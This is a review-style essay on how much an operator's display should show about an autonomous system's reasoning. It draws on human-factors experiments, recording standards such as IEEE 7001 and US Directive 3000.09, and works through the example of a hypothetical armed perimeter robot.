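Experiments mostly support showing an operator the reasons for a machine's proposal. Adding predictions, information about uncertainty or further facts has sometimes helped too, but has sometimes cancelled the benefit of showing the reasons. Many of the participants were students who chose routes or watched a simulated vehicle, and those tasks differ considerably from having twelve seconds to stop a shot.

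### How such an experiment works

Experimenters give people the same task with several versions of a display, each showing more than the last. For the perimeter robot, the first version might show only a request to fire. The second might add the reasons (a person, a long object, past the 100-metre line), and the third might add the 70 per cent probability that the object is a rifle. Some give every participant all the versions and compare each person's results across them. Others give each version to a separate group, which requires more people but stops practice with one display from affecting results with the next.

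The most useful measure is whether participants accept or reject each piece of the machine's advice, provided that some of it is wrong. Suppose the robot requests permission for 100 shots, 80 of them justified. An operator who approves everything accepts all 80 justified shots but rejects none of the 20 unjustified ones. Experimenters therefore count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. Otherwise, a display that only made operators approve more requests could look like an improvement.

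The experiments usually time the decision too. They often measure situation awareness by freezing the simulation and asking participants what the robot is doing, why, and what will happen next. Participants then rate their workload on a NASA questionnaire that covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things. They also rate how much they trust the machine and how usable they find the display. High trust is not a good result in itself, because an operator should distrust a robot that mistakes staffs for rifles.

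### Do operators understand the robot better?

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested an early display for the Army Research Laboratory's robotic squad member on 45 college students, in three groups of fifteen. The first group saw the robot on a map, with four icons that turned green, yellow or red to show the state of its battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second group also saw zones that would help or hinder the robot, such as smooth ground or an area under enemy shelling. The third group's display added a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of the route and showed which zones were uncertain.

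The students only had to watch and answer questions during six simulated journeys. On the four questions that Boyce and colleagues used to compare all three groups, the groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent. A combined test found a difference between the groups (p = 0.014), but none of the follow-up comparisons was significant, and the abstract reports no significant difference. The first group did best at naming the resources that were currently green, with 92 per cent against 86 and 87. The zones on the map may have drawn the other students' attention away from the icons, but the groups were so small that the difference could be chance.

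The gap was much larger when the experimenters asked why a resource had fallen. The first group scored 31 per cent, the second 86 and the third 79. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the comparison because the first group's display did not contain the answer. That was fair to the students, but an operator may need the answer and can't get it from a display that omits it, however closely they look.

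Selkowitz and colleagues later tested four versions of a display for the same robot, while participants also watched for threats. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, people who saw predictions as well as reasons were better at saying why the robot had acted and what would happen to it next. For example, a forecast that the battery will run low could make it obvious why the robot has taken a shorter route. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement.

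Few other experiments have measured understanding directly. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's defence science agency and found that only one, by Selkowitz and colleagues, had measured situation awareness. The usual theory is that people who see more understand the machine better, trust it to the right degree and therefore make better decisions. Most of the experimenters measured the decisions but didn't check whether better understanding had produced them.

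### Do they catch more of the machine's mistakes?

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with a simulated force of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan, and the participant picked one. Sometimes the second choice was the right answer. Every participant used all three displays. The simplest showed only the plans, and the next added the reasons for them, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in text and in a diagram. The fullest also showed what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

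Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller displays and the improvement over the simplest one. The figures in the first row follow from these.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 45% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 33% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 19% |

Showing the reasons improved both kinds of decision. Showing the uncertainty made little difference when the software was right but helped a lot when it was wrong. A designer of an armed robot would hope for this pattern, in which the operator stops more wrong shots without blocking more justified ones. Even with the fullest display, people accepted nearly one in five wrong recommendations.

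*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an Australian study with unmanned vehicles, complicates the finding about uncertainty. It found that transparency helped people use automated advice more accurately, but information about the automation's confidence did not. This may be because a remark about fog gives the operator something to check on the map, whereas a level of confidence may only give her a reason to worry. The perimeter robot's 70 per cent is a level of confidence. A note that a wall hides the lower half of the object would be more like the remark about fog, and she could respond by switching cameras.

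Extra information can also make people less careful. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while software suggested route changes. They also had to answer messages from headquarters and look for threats. The software's simplest message contained only the recommendation to change route. A fuller one included the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the fullest added the age of the report, such as one hour.

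In the first of two experiments, people who saw the reason accepted significantly fewer bad suggestions than people who saw the simplest message. Adding the age of the report removed this advantage. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted, but participants had no way to check, and Wright and colleagues attribute the setback to this ambiguity. The perimeter robot's patrol list raises the same problem. An operator warned that the list dates from 6 p.m. learns only that it may be wrong, unless they can ring the guard commander.

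In the second experiment, participants also saw information about the software's proposed route. This time the reasons had little effect overall, and differences between people mattered more. When the display included reasons, participants whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency did worse than the others. They may have taken the presence of a reason as a sign that somebody had already checked it.

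In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied recommendations and additional information separately in a simulated task with uninhabited vehicles. Recommendations by themselves made decisions faster and more accurate. The researchers expected additional information to help most when people had no recommendation to follow. Participants did seem to study the information more closely without a recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. A console that shows the evidence but leaves out the machine's recommendation, so that the operator has to think for herself, may therefore lead to worse decisions.

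This result counts against protecting operators from the machine's influence, but it may depend on how often the machine is right, because people who simply copy good recommendations will also score well.

### Do they trust it for good reasons?

In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, the people who accepted the fewest of the software's bad suggestions also tended to report trusting it least. A manufacturer that chose a display based on how much users said they trusted the system would therefore have rejected the display that made them most careful.

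The trust ratings follow no clear pattern. In the early experiment by Boyce and colleagues, trust rose during the session only in the middle group, from 57.2 to 60.7 points on one questionnaire, and a second questionnaire showed no such effect. Mercado and colleagues found more trust in the software's decisions when the display included uncertainty, but Selkowitz and colleagues found that trust was highest when the display included predictions and that adding uncertainty didn't raise it further. *Review of Explainable Decision Support*, a 2025 survey of work on autonomous ships, may help explain why designers still add explanations.

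 The review reports that explanations consistently improve people's understanding, even though they do not always increase trust.

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) examines how trust changes when a robot departs from an agreed plan. In a virtual military mission, 82 people, mostly in their twenties, followed a four-legged robot to a supply drop and counted barrels that might be bombs. During training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. In the mission, it turned off early and headed for the riverbed. Half the participants heard a computer voice give regular updates, including the explanation that the river had dried up and a faster route was available. The other half received no updates.

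Immediately after the turn, people who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale. Over the whole mission, trust averaged 5.1 with the explanation and 4.3 without it, and the updates did not increase reported workload. About half of each group then learned that the riverbed contained quicksand and the mission had failed, so the explanation had been wrong, or at least incomplete. Trust fell after this news, but the gain in trust from hearing an explanation did not differ significantly between successful and failed missions.

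Kox and colleagues regard this protection of trust as a benefit, and it is when the robot has a good reason for surprising its team. With an armed robot, it could also be dangerous, because a plausible explanation for a wrong action might preserve the operator's trust when she should lose it. The experiment cannot settle this because the participants had no way to overrule the robot.

### What does the extra detail cost?

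In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the fuller displays did not lengthen decisions. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different interface, people again performed best with the fullest display, but decisions took significantly longer as the display became fuller. Chen and colleagues think the participants needed the extra time to read and process the information. The layout may also have contributed, because Stowers and colleagues had moved most of the explanation to a separate area below the map.

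A study by Helldin and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues also describe, is closer to the perimeter robot's task. People identified targets with the help of an automatic classifier. Information about the sensors' accuracy and the result's uncertainty helped them classify more targets correctly, but they took longer and had a higher workload.

Slower decisions seem to be the less common result. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in most studies more transparency shortened decisions or left their length unchanged. Gegoff and colleagues found that people decided faster and reported a lower workload with a high level of additional information than with a medium one. More detail can save time if it replaces work the operator would otherwise do. If the console shows that the man will reach the fence in seventy seconds, the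 operator does not have to estimate this from his distance and pace.

Most experiments have found no significant effect on workload, but that does not prove there was none. In the study by Boyce and colleagues, average workload ratings were 38, 37 and 41 out of 100, and individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 17. With fifteen people in each group, a difference between two groups had to be about 18 points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports needing 73 people for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a small to medium effect on accuracy. Questionnaires may also miss some of the effort. An earlier review found a possible increase in workload in one study that measured pupil width.

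Usability ratings are even less consistent. Mercado and colleagues' participants preferred the displays that gave reasons to the one that didn't. In an early report by Stowers and colleagues, people performed best with the display that showed uncertainty but rated it lowest. Wright and colleagues found that the message that gave a reason made people more careful but received lower ratings. People may dislike being made to think, so a designer who relies on satisfaction ratings could remove the information that prevents mistakes.

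### Does the same hold for many robots?

When one person supervises hundreds of robots, the designer has to decide whether to show each one individually. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, had a single operator supervise four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group searched for the most valuable target within 500 metres and then moved its base there. The operator helped the groups choose and tried to keep two groups from choosing the same target. One display showed every drone, and the other showed each group in a more abstract form.

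The team also varied the software the drones used to reach a decision, and no combination of display and software was best on every measure. In an earlier evaluation, the abstract display had led to better results and reduced the differences between people with different abilities. Roundtree and colleagues also describe an experiment on predicting how a swarm would move. Predictions were most accurate with either an ellipse drawn around the swarm or a display of every robot's position and heading. Describing an ellipse takes five numbers, while the positions and headings of 200 robots take 600, so the ellipse would be much easier to send over a weak radio link.

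An experiment with physical robots also had mixed results. Patel and colleagues had nine pairs of students use nine small robots to push objects into a goal area. The students used four displays on a tablet: one without information, one with labels on the robots, one with panels at the edges of the screen, and one with both. They rated the combined display highest for the amount and quality of information and for understanding what their partner intended. But they trusted the system most, and felt least frustrated, with only the panels.

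Summaries can also help people who operate a single robot. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) found that high-level indicators reduced people's workload and helped them react faster when they had to change the robot's level of autonomy. An operator might similarly benefit from a single indicator showing that fog has made the thermal camera unreliable.

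Roundtree and colleagues' task depended on where the whole group went, so their results are little evidence about a single robot that is about to fire.

### Why do the results disagree?

The reviews differ on how much operators benefit. Bhaskara concluded in 2017 that showing operators reasons seemed to improve performance, that adding further information did not reliably improve it, and that too much information might overwhelm them. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, were more optimistic. They searched 1,714 articles and kept 17 experiments published up to January 2021, about half of them military. They found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. They did not extend this conclusion to people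 who only monitored.

Some of the disagreement arises because experimenters have used "high transparency" to mean different things. For Mercado and colleagues it included uncertainty, and in the convoy experiments it included the age of a report. In an earlier route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, it included predictions of a route's fuel and battery use. People who saw these predictions used significantly more fuel than people who saw only the reasons.

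| Information added | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Judging advice (Mercado; Wright, first convoy experiment) | Judging advice when people already knew about both routes (Wright, second convoy experiment) |
| Predictions | Understanding the robot (Selkowitz) | Saving fuel (Wright, route planning) |
| Uncertainty | Rejecting wrong plans (Mercado); classifying targets (Helldin) | Understanding the robot (Selkowitz) |
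| Age of a report | – | Judging advice (Wright, first convoy experiment) |

The designs also make it hard to separate these effects. Each fuller display usually contained everything in the simpler one, so the experiments show the effect of adding predictions to reasons, but not the effect of predictions alone. Chen and her colleagues suggested in 2014 that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasons. When Bhaskara wrote, nobody had tested this or established whether time pressure would cancel the benefits of transparency.

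The kind of error a machine makes may matter more than how often it makes one. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the software sometimes recommended the wrong plan, but the information supporting the recommendation was always accurate, so participants could find the mistake by reasoning from it. The perimeter robot might instead get the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a staff for a rifle, and a fuller list of reasons would then not help the operator find the mistake. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* mentions work in which greater transparency made people's decisions less accurate because they became more inclined to agree with the automation.

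### Would a trained operator do the same?

Boyce and colleagues tested students in two-hour sessions that included about 45 minutes of training. Professional operators would know the symbols better and might have attention to spare for details that distracted beginners. They would also have habits that students could not form in two hours, such as approving requests because many earlier ones were correct.

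Professionals may also look for different things. Air traffic controllers in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) judged software by whether it had picked out the aircraft that mattered and whether its plan suited them. They often found that it fell short of good controlling, and adjusted their trust accordingly. Students who had just learned the task would have lacked that standard. A soldier who has spent years on guard duty might check whether the robot has noticed the flock of sheep behind the man and, if the flock isn't on the screen, conclude that the software has misunderstood the scene.

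An experiment also needs far more mistakes than an acceptable weapon would make. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* gave each participant 150 missions. If the perimeter robot made one wrong request in a thousand, only about one such session in seven would contain any mistake, and the experimenters would learn almost nothing about correct rejections. They have to use a machine that errs often, which keeps participants suspicious. An operator whose robot has been right for months may pay much less attention to the same display.

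No lives were at risk in these experiments, and a participant who accepted a poor route lost a few points or some simulated fuel. Real danger might make an operator study the evidence more carefully, or it might narrow her attention to the supposed rifle. We can't tell from these experiments which is more likely.

The largest gap concerns the operator's position in or on the loop. Mercado and colleagues' participants came closest to being in the loop, because the software waited for them to choose between two plans, but they could not reject both. The students who watched the robotic squad member and the people who followed Kox and colleagues' robot to the river were not on the loop, because they could not stop the robots. Ruff and colleagues did vary the operator's position when they compared consent with exception, but they were studying levels of automation, not amounts of detail on the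 screen.

A display that makes people more accurate but slower would help an operator in the loop, but could lead an operator on the loop to stop fewer wrong shots. Mercado and colleagues' figures can illustrate this, although their fullest display did not slow people down. People rejected 67 of every 100 wrong plans when shown reasons alone, and 81 when uncertainty was added. Suppose these plans were shots with a countdown, and that every stop command arrived in time with the simpler display. If the fuller display delayed more than 14 of the 81 stop commands past the deadline, about one in six, operators would stop fewer wrong shots than with the simpler one. The same delays would let no extra wrong shots through if the operator were in the loop, because each shot would wait for approval.

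An experiment could test this directly by giving trained operators the same displays with two versions of a simulated robot, one that waits for approval and one that fires when the countdown ends. The experimenters would count the wrong shots fired and the justified shots not fired. They would also need to include cases in which the robot's stated reasons were false, because a fuller display might do the most harm then.

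## How can full recording be combined with a usable display?

A robot can record as much data as is practical, show the operator a small selection, and let her call up the rest. The recorder should copy the data before any software selects what to display. Otherwise the recording will have the same gaps as the screen, and an investigator won't be able to find out what the operator was not shown.

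*Embodied AI* (2025) proposes standards requiring robots to carry black boxes that record sensor input and, if possible, the robot's reasoning in the minutes before an adverse event. The perimeter robot needs to record more than this, because engineers also need recordings from nights when nothing happened. Each additional screen that can access the recordings gives data thieves another target.

### Summary with detail on request

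The simplest way to shorten a display is to show a summary that the operator can expand. ABOD3, a plan viewer from the University of Bath, does this for robots whose software follows a plan written by a programmer. The plan consists of a few drives, which are possible goals, each with a priority and a condition that triggers it. The Bath group's test robot, R5, is a small tracked vehicle that searches a room for people. Its plan has six drives, including one that keeps it roaming, one that backs it away from obstacles, and one that puts it to sleep to save the battery. Each drive has a tree of smaller steps beneath it.

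Whenever R5 starts, completes or fails a step, it sends a line of text over Wi-Fi to a server, which stores it. ABOD3 uses this feed to light up its diagram. Users can hide the small steps and see only the drives. Theodorou and colleagues also want developers to be able to select a box and trace the sensor reading that triggered it.

*Robots That Make Sense* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham, 2019) describes a phone version that draws the drives next to the robot in the camera picture. Because the screen is small, it shows only the top of the plan until the user taps a drive, which opens that branch and hides everything else. This would be dangerous on an armed robot's console, because an operator who had opened "patrol" to see why the robot turned left would not see "fire" light up. The firing mode, the countdown and the stop button should stay visible in the same place whatever she opens.

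Detail on request also takes time to arrive. An uncompressed thermal image of 640 by 480 points, at two bytes a point, is about 4.9 megabits and takes 2.5 seconds to send at 2 megabits a second. If the perimeter robot's operator asks for one, she waits about 4.5 seconds, including one second for her request to travel and one for the picture's own delay. An operator in the loop can wait that long. For an operator on the loop, the wait would use up more than a third of a twelve-second countdown, so the robot should send the picture before she asks.

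A more basic weakness of showing details only on request is that people request only the details they suspect might matter. If nothing in the summary looks wrong, the operator has no reason to open the details.

### The Bath group's test of a live diagram

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether ABOD3 helped people understand R5. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. The experimenters divided them into two groups with a similar gender balance and number of programmers. One group saw only the robot, while the other also saw the drives lighting up in time with its behaviour. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. One researcher marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

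In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes. The experimenters turned on a large screen showing the diagram for some periods and turned it off for others.

| Average score for understanding | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Online video (22 and 23 people) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Real robot (28 and 27 people) | 1.89 | 3.52 |

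The paper gives the maximum score as 6 in both experiments, although it also reports counting an extra question at the science centre. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013). But the people with the diagram scored little more than half the maximum at best. Some participants with technical degrees thought the robot was mapping the room, and one wondered whether it was about to throw something into a bucket.

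At the science centre, 89 per cent of the people with the diagram said they understood what the robot was trying to do, compared with 50 per cent of those without it. The diagram seems to have increased people's confidence more than their understanding, which would be a problem for someone guarding a fence.

Their answers about sleep also show that people can miss an item that is lit up on the screen. The diagram lit up the sleep drive whenever the robot stood still with its lights off. When the experimenters asked the online participants why the robot stopped every so often, only one person who had seen the diagram mentioned sleep. The question was ambiguous, because the robot also paused to scan the room. The experimenters reworded it for the science centre, but only six of the 55 visitors answered correctly, so at least 21 of the 27 who saw the diagram did not.

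The observers were untrained, and Wortham and colleagues deliberately studied people who had not expected to deal with the robot. A soldier would know the six drives before her first shift and would need the diagram to see which one was active.

The evidence for the phone version is weaker. Rotsidis and colleagues expected it to improve understanding, but the results they report are 45 participants' ratings of their impressions of the robot. They conclude that people with the app found the robot more alive, livelier and friendlier, which are qualities that matter little in a sentry gun. The paper is also inconsistent about which group had the app.

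### Alerts and displays that change

An alert saves the operator from having to ask, because software interrupts her when a value crosses a set limit. Theodorou and colleagues point out that misbehaviour is often easier to recognise than to diagnose, because software with a model of its surroundings can detect that its readings don't fit the model without identifying the cause. For instance, the perimeter robot could keep a map of the fence posts. If forty posts should be in view and the camera finds three, its lens may have fogged up, and the operator should be alerted before she believes "no persons detected". This check works even when the classifier fails, provided that it measures the picture directly and doesn't use the classifier's output.

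Alerts about people are harder to design, because most people near a fence are harmless. Suppose 200 people approach in a year and four are armed. An alert that catches all four, but also goes off for 10 per cent of the other 196, will sound about 24 times, and about 20 of those alerts will be false. With five false alerts for every true one, the operator will probably expect the next to be false too. Designers can reduce false alerts by making the system less sensitive, but it may then miss one of the four armed people.

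The display can also change with the phase of the mission. While nobody is near the fence, the console could show the map, the weather and the state of the equipment. When the robot detects a person, the picture and the identification could fill most of the screen, and during a countdown the screen could show only the grounds for the shot and the time left. This depends on the robot recognising the phase correctly. If it classifies a man as a deer, the console will keep showing the map, the weather and the state of the equipment instead of switching to the picture of him.

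Software could instead simplify the display when the operator seems overloaded. In the OFFSET swarm trials, body-worn sensors indicated overload for only a few minutes at a time, so the software might need to hide information only briefly. But an operator is often busiest because something has gone wrong, and the software may hide the item that explains it. The operator also can't tell whether a warning disappeared because the fault ended or because the software hid it. Displaying a count of hidden warnings would remove that doubt and add only one number to the screen.

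### Several robots, or a second person

For an operator who supervises eight robots, one group symbol can replace eight separate displays. The symbol should show the worst value in the group, such as the lowest battery charge or the shortest countdown, because an average can hide the one robot that matters. The symbol would still hide the second-shortest countdown. Allowing only one countdown at a time, while the other robots hold their fire, could avoid this problem. The operator would then be on the loop for one robot and in the loop for the other seven, which fits the eleven seconds she needs for each alert. However, holding fire would give attackers more time in a coordinated attack.

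A technician could also relieve the operator by monitoring the radio links, lenses, batteries and recorders of every robot on the base, leaving the operator to watch the people outside the fence. Rotsidis and colleagues' system shows that this is technically simple. They put a server between the robot and the phones so that several people could connect at once and each could open a different part of the plan. They did not test whether two people supervise a robot better than one.

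The server in that system filters out low-level information before it sends anything to the phones, so a second user can't correct an error in data that neither of them receives. Each may also assume that the other is watching. If the technician notices that the picture has frozen and has to call the operator, the countdown may end before she answers. The technician should therefore have his own button that makes the robot wait for approval but can't make it fire.

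### Replay after the mission

ABOD3 can play a stored log alongside a video of the robot, and Theodorou and colleagues planned to add a fast-forward function. Replay lets people examine data that would have overwhelmed them during the mission. If twenty people approached the fence during a twelve-hour shift, for three minutes each, the operator and an instructor could review every approach in an hour.

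Inquiries should not wait until somebody dies. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes how organisations such as airlines and hospitals conduct hundreds or thousands of small inquiries a year, including into failures that harmed nobody. These take days or weeks, whereas a national investigation can take months or years. If the classifier mistook the shepherd's staff for a rifle twice in one night, that would warrant a small inquiry.

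Replay can mislead viewers who know how the event ended. If they are also looking at the full log, they may wonder how the operator overlooked an entry that never appeared on her console. The instructor should therefore start by replaying the operator's screen at its original speed.

### Separate levels for users and investigators

In a 2017 Robohub article, Alan Winfield argued that an autonomous system must be transparent to different groups in different ways. The engineers' association IEEE built a standard on this idea, IEEE 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2022). Its five groups are users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard sets five levels of transparency for each group.

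Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, summarise the draft's levels for robots. Two of the groups match the operator's display and the recorder fairly closely:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the scene around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a written manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's outputs |
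| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators build on one another, but a designer can give users level 2 without level 1. Each group's level is also independent of the others, so a robot can reach level 5 for investigators without showing the operator a single log entry, and a simple screen does not justify a thin log. This separation suits an armed robot well because a standard with one overall score would push designers to show and record the same things.

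The draft leaves designers to choose the levels, preferably after assessing the ethical risks. In one of the paper's examples, a fictional company plans a cleaning robot for hospitals. It chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and 3 for investigators, and records that higher levels are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The maker of an armed robot would find it hard to justify the same levels in this way.

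The user levels fit a soldier less well. The draft treats users as non-experts, and *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* follows the published standard's specifications for non-expert users and bystanders, adding gestures and signs. In the draft's summary, all four user levels explain the robot in general or after it has acted. None requires the robot to announce its next action or show how long the user has to stop it. Asking "Why did you just do that?" is useful with a vacuum cleaner, but the shepherd needs an explanation before the robot acts. The investigator levels include the user's commands but don't mention what was on the user's screen.

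Winfield and colleagues hope that others will write more precise versions of the general standard for particular fields, such as vehicles and healthcare. A version for armed robots could fill both gaps. But as with the general standard, an assessor would only check that a feature is present, so a countdown could pass even if nobody could read it in time.

### One design for the perimeter robot

Suppose the control room has an operator and a technician, with a commander on call. The table lists what the robot records and who receives each item, depending on the operator's position.

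| Data item | Recorded | Human in the loop for firing | Human on the loop for firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if the operator does nothing | Every change and who made it | Operator: always on screen. Operator and commander: alert if it changes | The same |
| Time limit | Every limit, by the robot's and the console's clocks | Operator: with each request, how long her approval stays valid | Operator: alert, with the countdown on screen until it ends |
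| Thermal picture | Every frame from first detection until the person leaves | Operator: with each request, otherwise on request | Operator: alert when a person comes within 300 metres, then always on screen |
| Identification and its doubt | Every score | Operator: with each request, otherwise on request | Operator: always beside the picture |
| Age of the patrol list | Every update | Operator: with each request. Commander: alert after one hour | Operator and commander: alert after one hour |
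| Radio delay | Once a second | Operator: on request. Technician: alert if the link fails | Operator and technician: alert at 2.5 seconds there and back |
| Camera and recorder faults | Every self-test | Operator: with each request. Technician: alert | Operator and technician: alert |
| Decision log | All 50 entries a second | Technician: on request. Operator: in replay | The same |
| Operator's screen and buttons | Continuously | Instructor and investigator: in replay | The same |

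The earlier timings leave three of the twelve seconds for the signals to travel there and back, so an alert at 2.5 seconds comes just before the operator can no longer stop a shot.

An operator on the loop receives up to six kinds of alert and has less time to deal with them than she would in the loop. The designer can keep a warning about the radio from arriving during a countdown by making the robot wait for approval whenever the link is slow, the patrol list is old or the camera is faulty. The operator then has to take in only the figure, the identification, the mode and the clock in the four seconds she has to understand what is happening.

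### How to test the result

A test should reproduce the long quiet hours as well as the twelve seconds. If a staged attacker appears every five minutes, the operator will expect him. The experimenters could insert two simulated approaches into each twelve-hour shift, with the gun locked, without telling her when they will come. They would also have to inject faults, such as a fogged lens, a delayed link, a frozen picture, and a staff that the classifier labels a rifle with 99 per cent confidence, because smooth runs reveal little about accidents. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines, of which only about 20 per cent happened during undisturbed automatic operation.

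For each wrong shot, the experimenters should record whether the operator stopped it in time, tried too late or never tried. Late attempts suggest that the screen takes too long to read or the countdown is too short. If she never tried, she may have seen nothing that looked wrong. The experimenters also need to count the justified shots she blocked.

Such a test needs many trials. If operators stop all 60 wrong shots in a test, their true failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, they would have to stop about 300 in a row, which would take 150 shifts at two approaches a shift. Experimenters could run most trials at a faster tempo and use fewer full shifts to measure how much worse operators do when they are bored.

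A mock inquiry can test the recording. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with volunteers in a pretend warehouse. One volunteer, playing a worker called Paul, wore a powered frame that helps the arms lift. Paul scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later, Paul collapsed while lifting boxes alone. A recorder stored twelve values once a second. Two investigators, who had not seen the events or read the script, inspected the scene, interviewed six people and examined the log.

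They established the cause of Paul's accident with high confidence, because every value in the log fell to zero when the frame lost power. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his colleague, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle sensor readings out of the recording. The design table includes an alert for recorder faults because a recorder can lose part of its data like this without anyone noticing in time.

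The same project had staged an accident with a care robot in 2022, and RoboTIPS reports that the investigators correctly identified the robot's role. They too had both witnesses and data. After a real shooting, the witnesses may be dead, or may misremember events as badly as the crew of the Vincennes did.

For the perimeter robot, investigators should therefore first use only the recording to try to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it. The experimenters can check these conclusions because they know which fault they injected. The investigators could then interview the operator. If her account corrects a conclusion, the experimenters can ask whether the recorder should have captured the missing fact.

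### Who decides what the operator can notice?

All these techniques depend on somebody choosing what to leave out. In the Bath experiment, the researchers chose to show mainly the drives, for clarity. The perimeter robot's designer decides that a patrol list is out of date after an hour, and an operator who sees no warning at fifty minutes will probably assume the list is sound. The commander may raise the limit to six hours because the alerts annoy everyone, and an operator who can rearrange her own screen may hide the warning.

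A label such as "hostile approach" on the display makes part of the operator's decision for her. Showing the raw data instead would avoid this influence but would overload her. The people who drafted IEEE 7001 discussed a similar question, whether a log is enough or the system should also put the information in context. Winfield and colleagues note that any such context is the system's own interpretation, which could introduce bias or errors.

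The robot can at least record how the display's contents were selected, including every limit, every hidden item and the name of anyone who changed the selection. An investigator could then distinguish a warning the operator ignored from one her commander had switched off. Operators should also help choose what the display shows, though they can only ask for items they know about.

Random checks can find some of the mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Suppose the software dismisses 100 warm shapes a night as animals, and once a week one of them is really a man. If the operator looks at 20 of the dismissed pictures each night, chosen at random, she has a one-in-five chance of seeing any particular mistake. After ten weeks, the chance that she has seen at least one is 89 per cent. At four seconds a picture, this takes 80 seconds a night, which she can easily spare on a quiet shift. Random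 checks cannot reveal a man who walked through a gap between the cameras, because there is no picture of him.

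## What do military rules require, and can compliance be checked?

American rules require a weapon's display to be understandable to a trained operator. They do not require a human in the loop for every shot or specify what the weapon must record. Outsiders can read some of these rules but can rarely find out whether a particular weapon complies.

### Displays and data in Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and replaced in 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the perimeter robot would have to meet it whether its operator was in or on the loop. The 2023 edition requires the display and controls to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give transparent feedback on the system's status, and to include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

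In the directive's one example, an understandable display clearly indicates which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. A line reading "engagement pending" would not do this, because the operator couldn't tell whether the robot was waiting for her. But a designer could follow the example and still leave out the 70 per cent estimate, the age of the patrol list and the seconds remaining. "Status" might include all of these, or only the battery and the radio link.

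A separate clause calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". How fully they must meet this standard depends on how much harm an unintended engagement could do. Nobody can audit a shot without a record of it, so an investigator could cite this clause to request a log of the shepherd's death. But the clause does not mention sensor readings, decisions or the operator's screen, and it sets no period for keeping records. A manufacturer that had documented only its training images might therefore claim to have complied.

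The directive does require the armed services to collect "system data", following instructions from the Department's testing director, once a weapon has passed its first operational tests. The purpose is to make sure later changes have not weakened important safety features. For this, the director might ask only for the number of false identifications each month, but a monthly total would not help anyone investigate a particular false identification.

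The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense directive had no audit clause, but it required "traceable feedback" on status, which the 2023 edition changed to "transparent feedback". Traceable feedback could mean that someone can follow the word "armed" on the screen back to the picture that produced it, while transparent feedback may only have to be clear to the person reading it. The 2023 edition uses "traceable" in the Department's ethical principles for AI, where it concerns how well personnel understand the technology and its development, including data sources and design documents. This knowledge helps explain how the developers built the classifier, but not why it mistook a staff for a rifle on a particular night. The 2023 edition therefore calls for more auditing in general, but arguably less of the kind that could explain that mistake to the shepherd's family.

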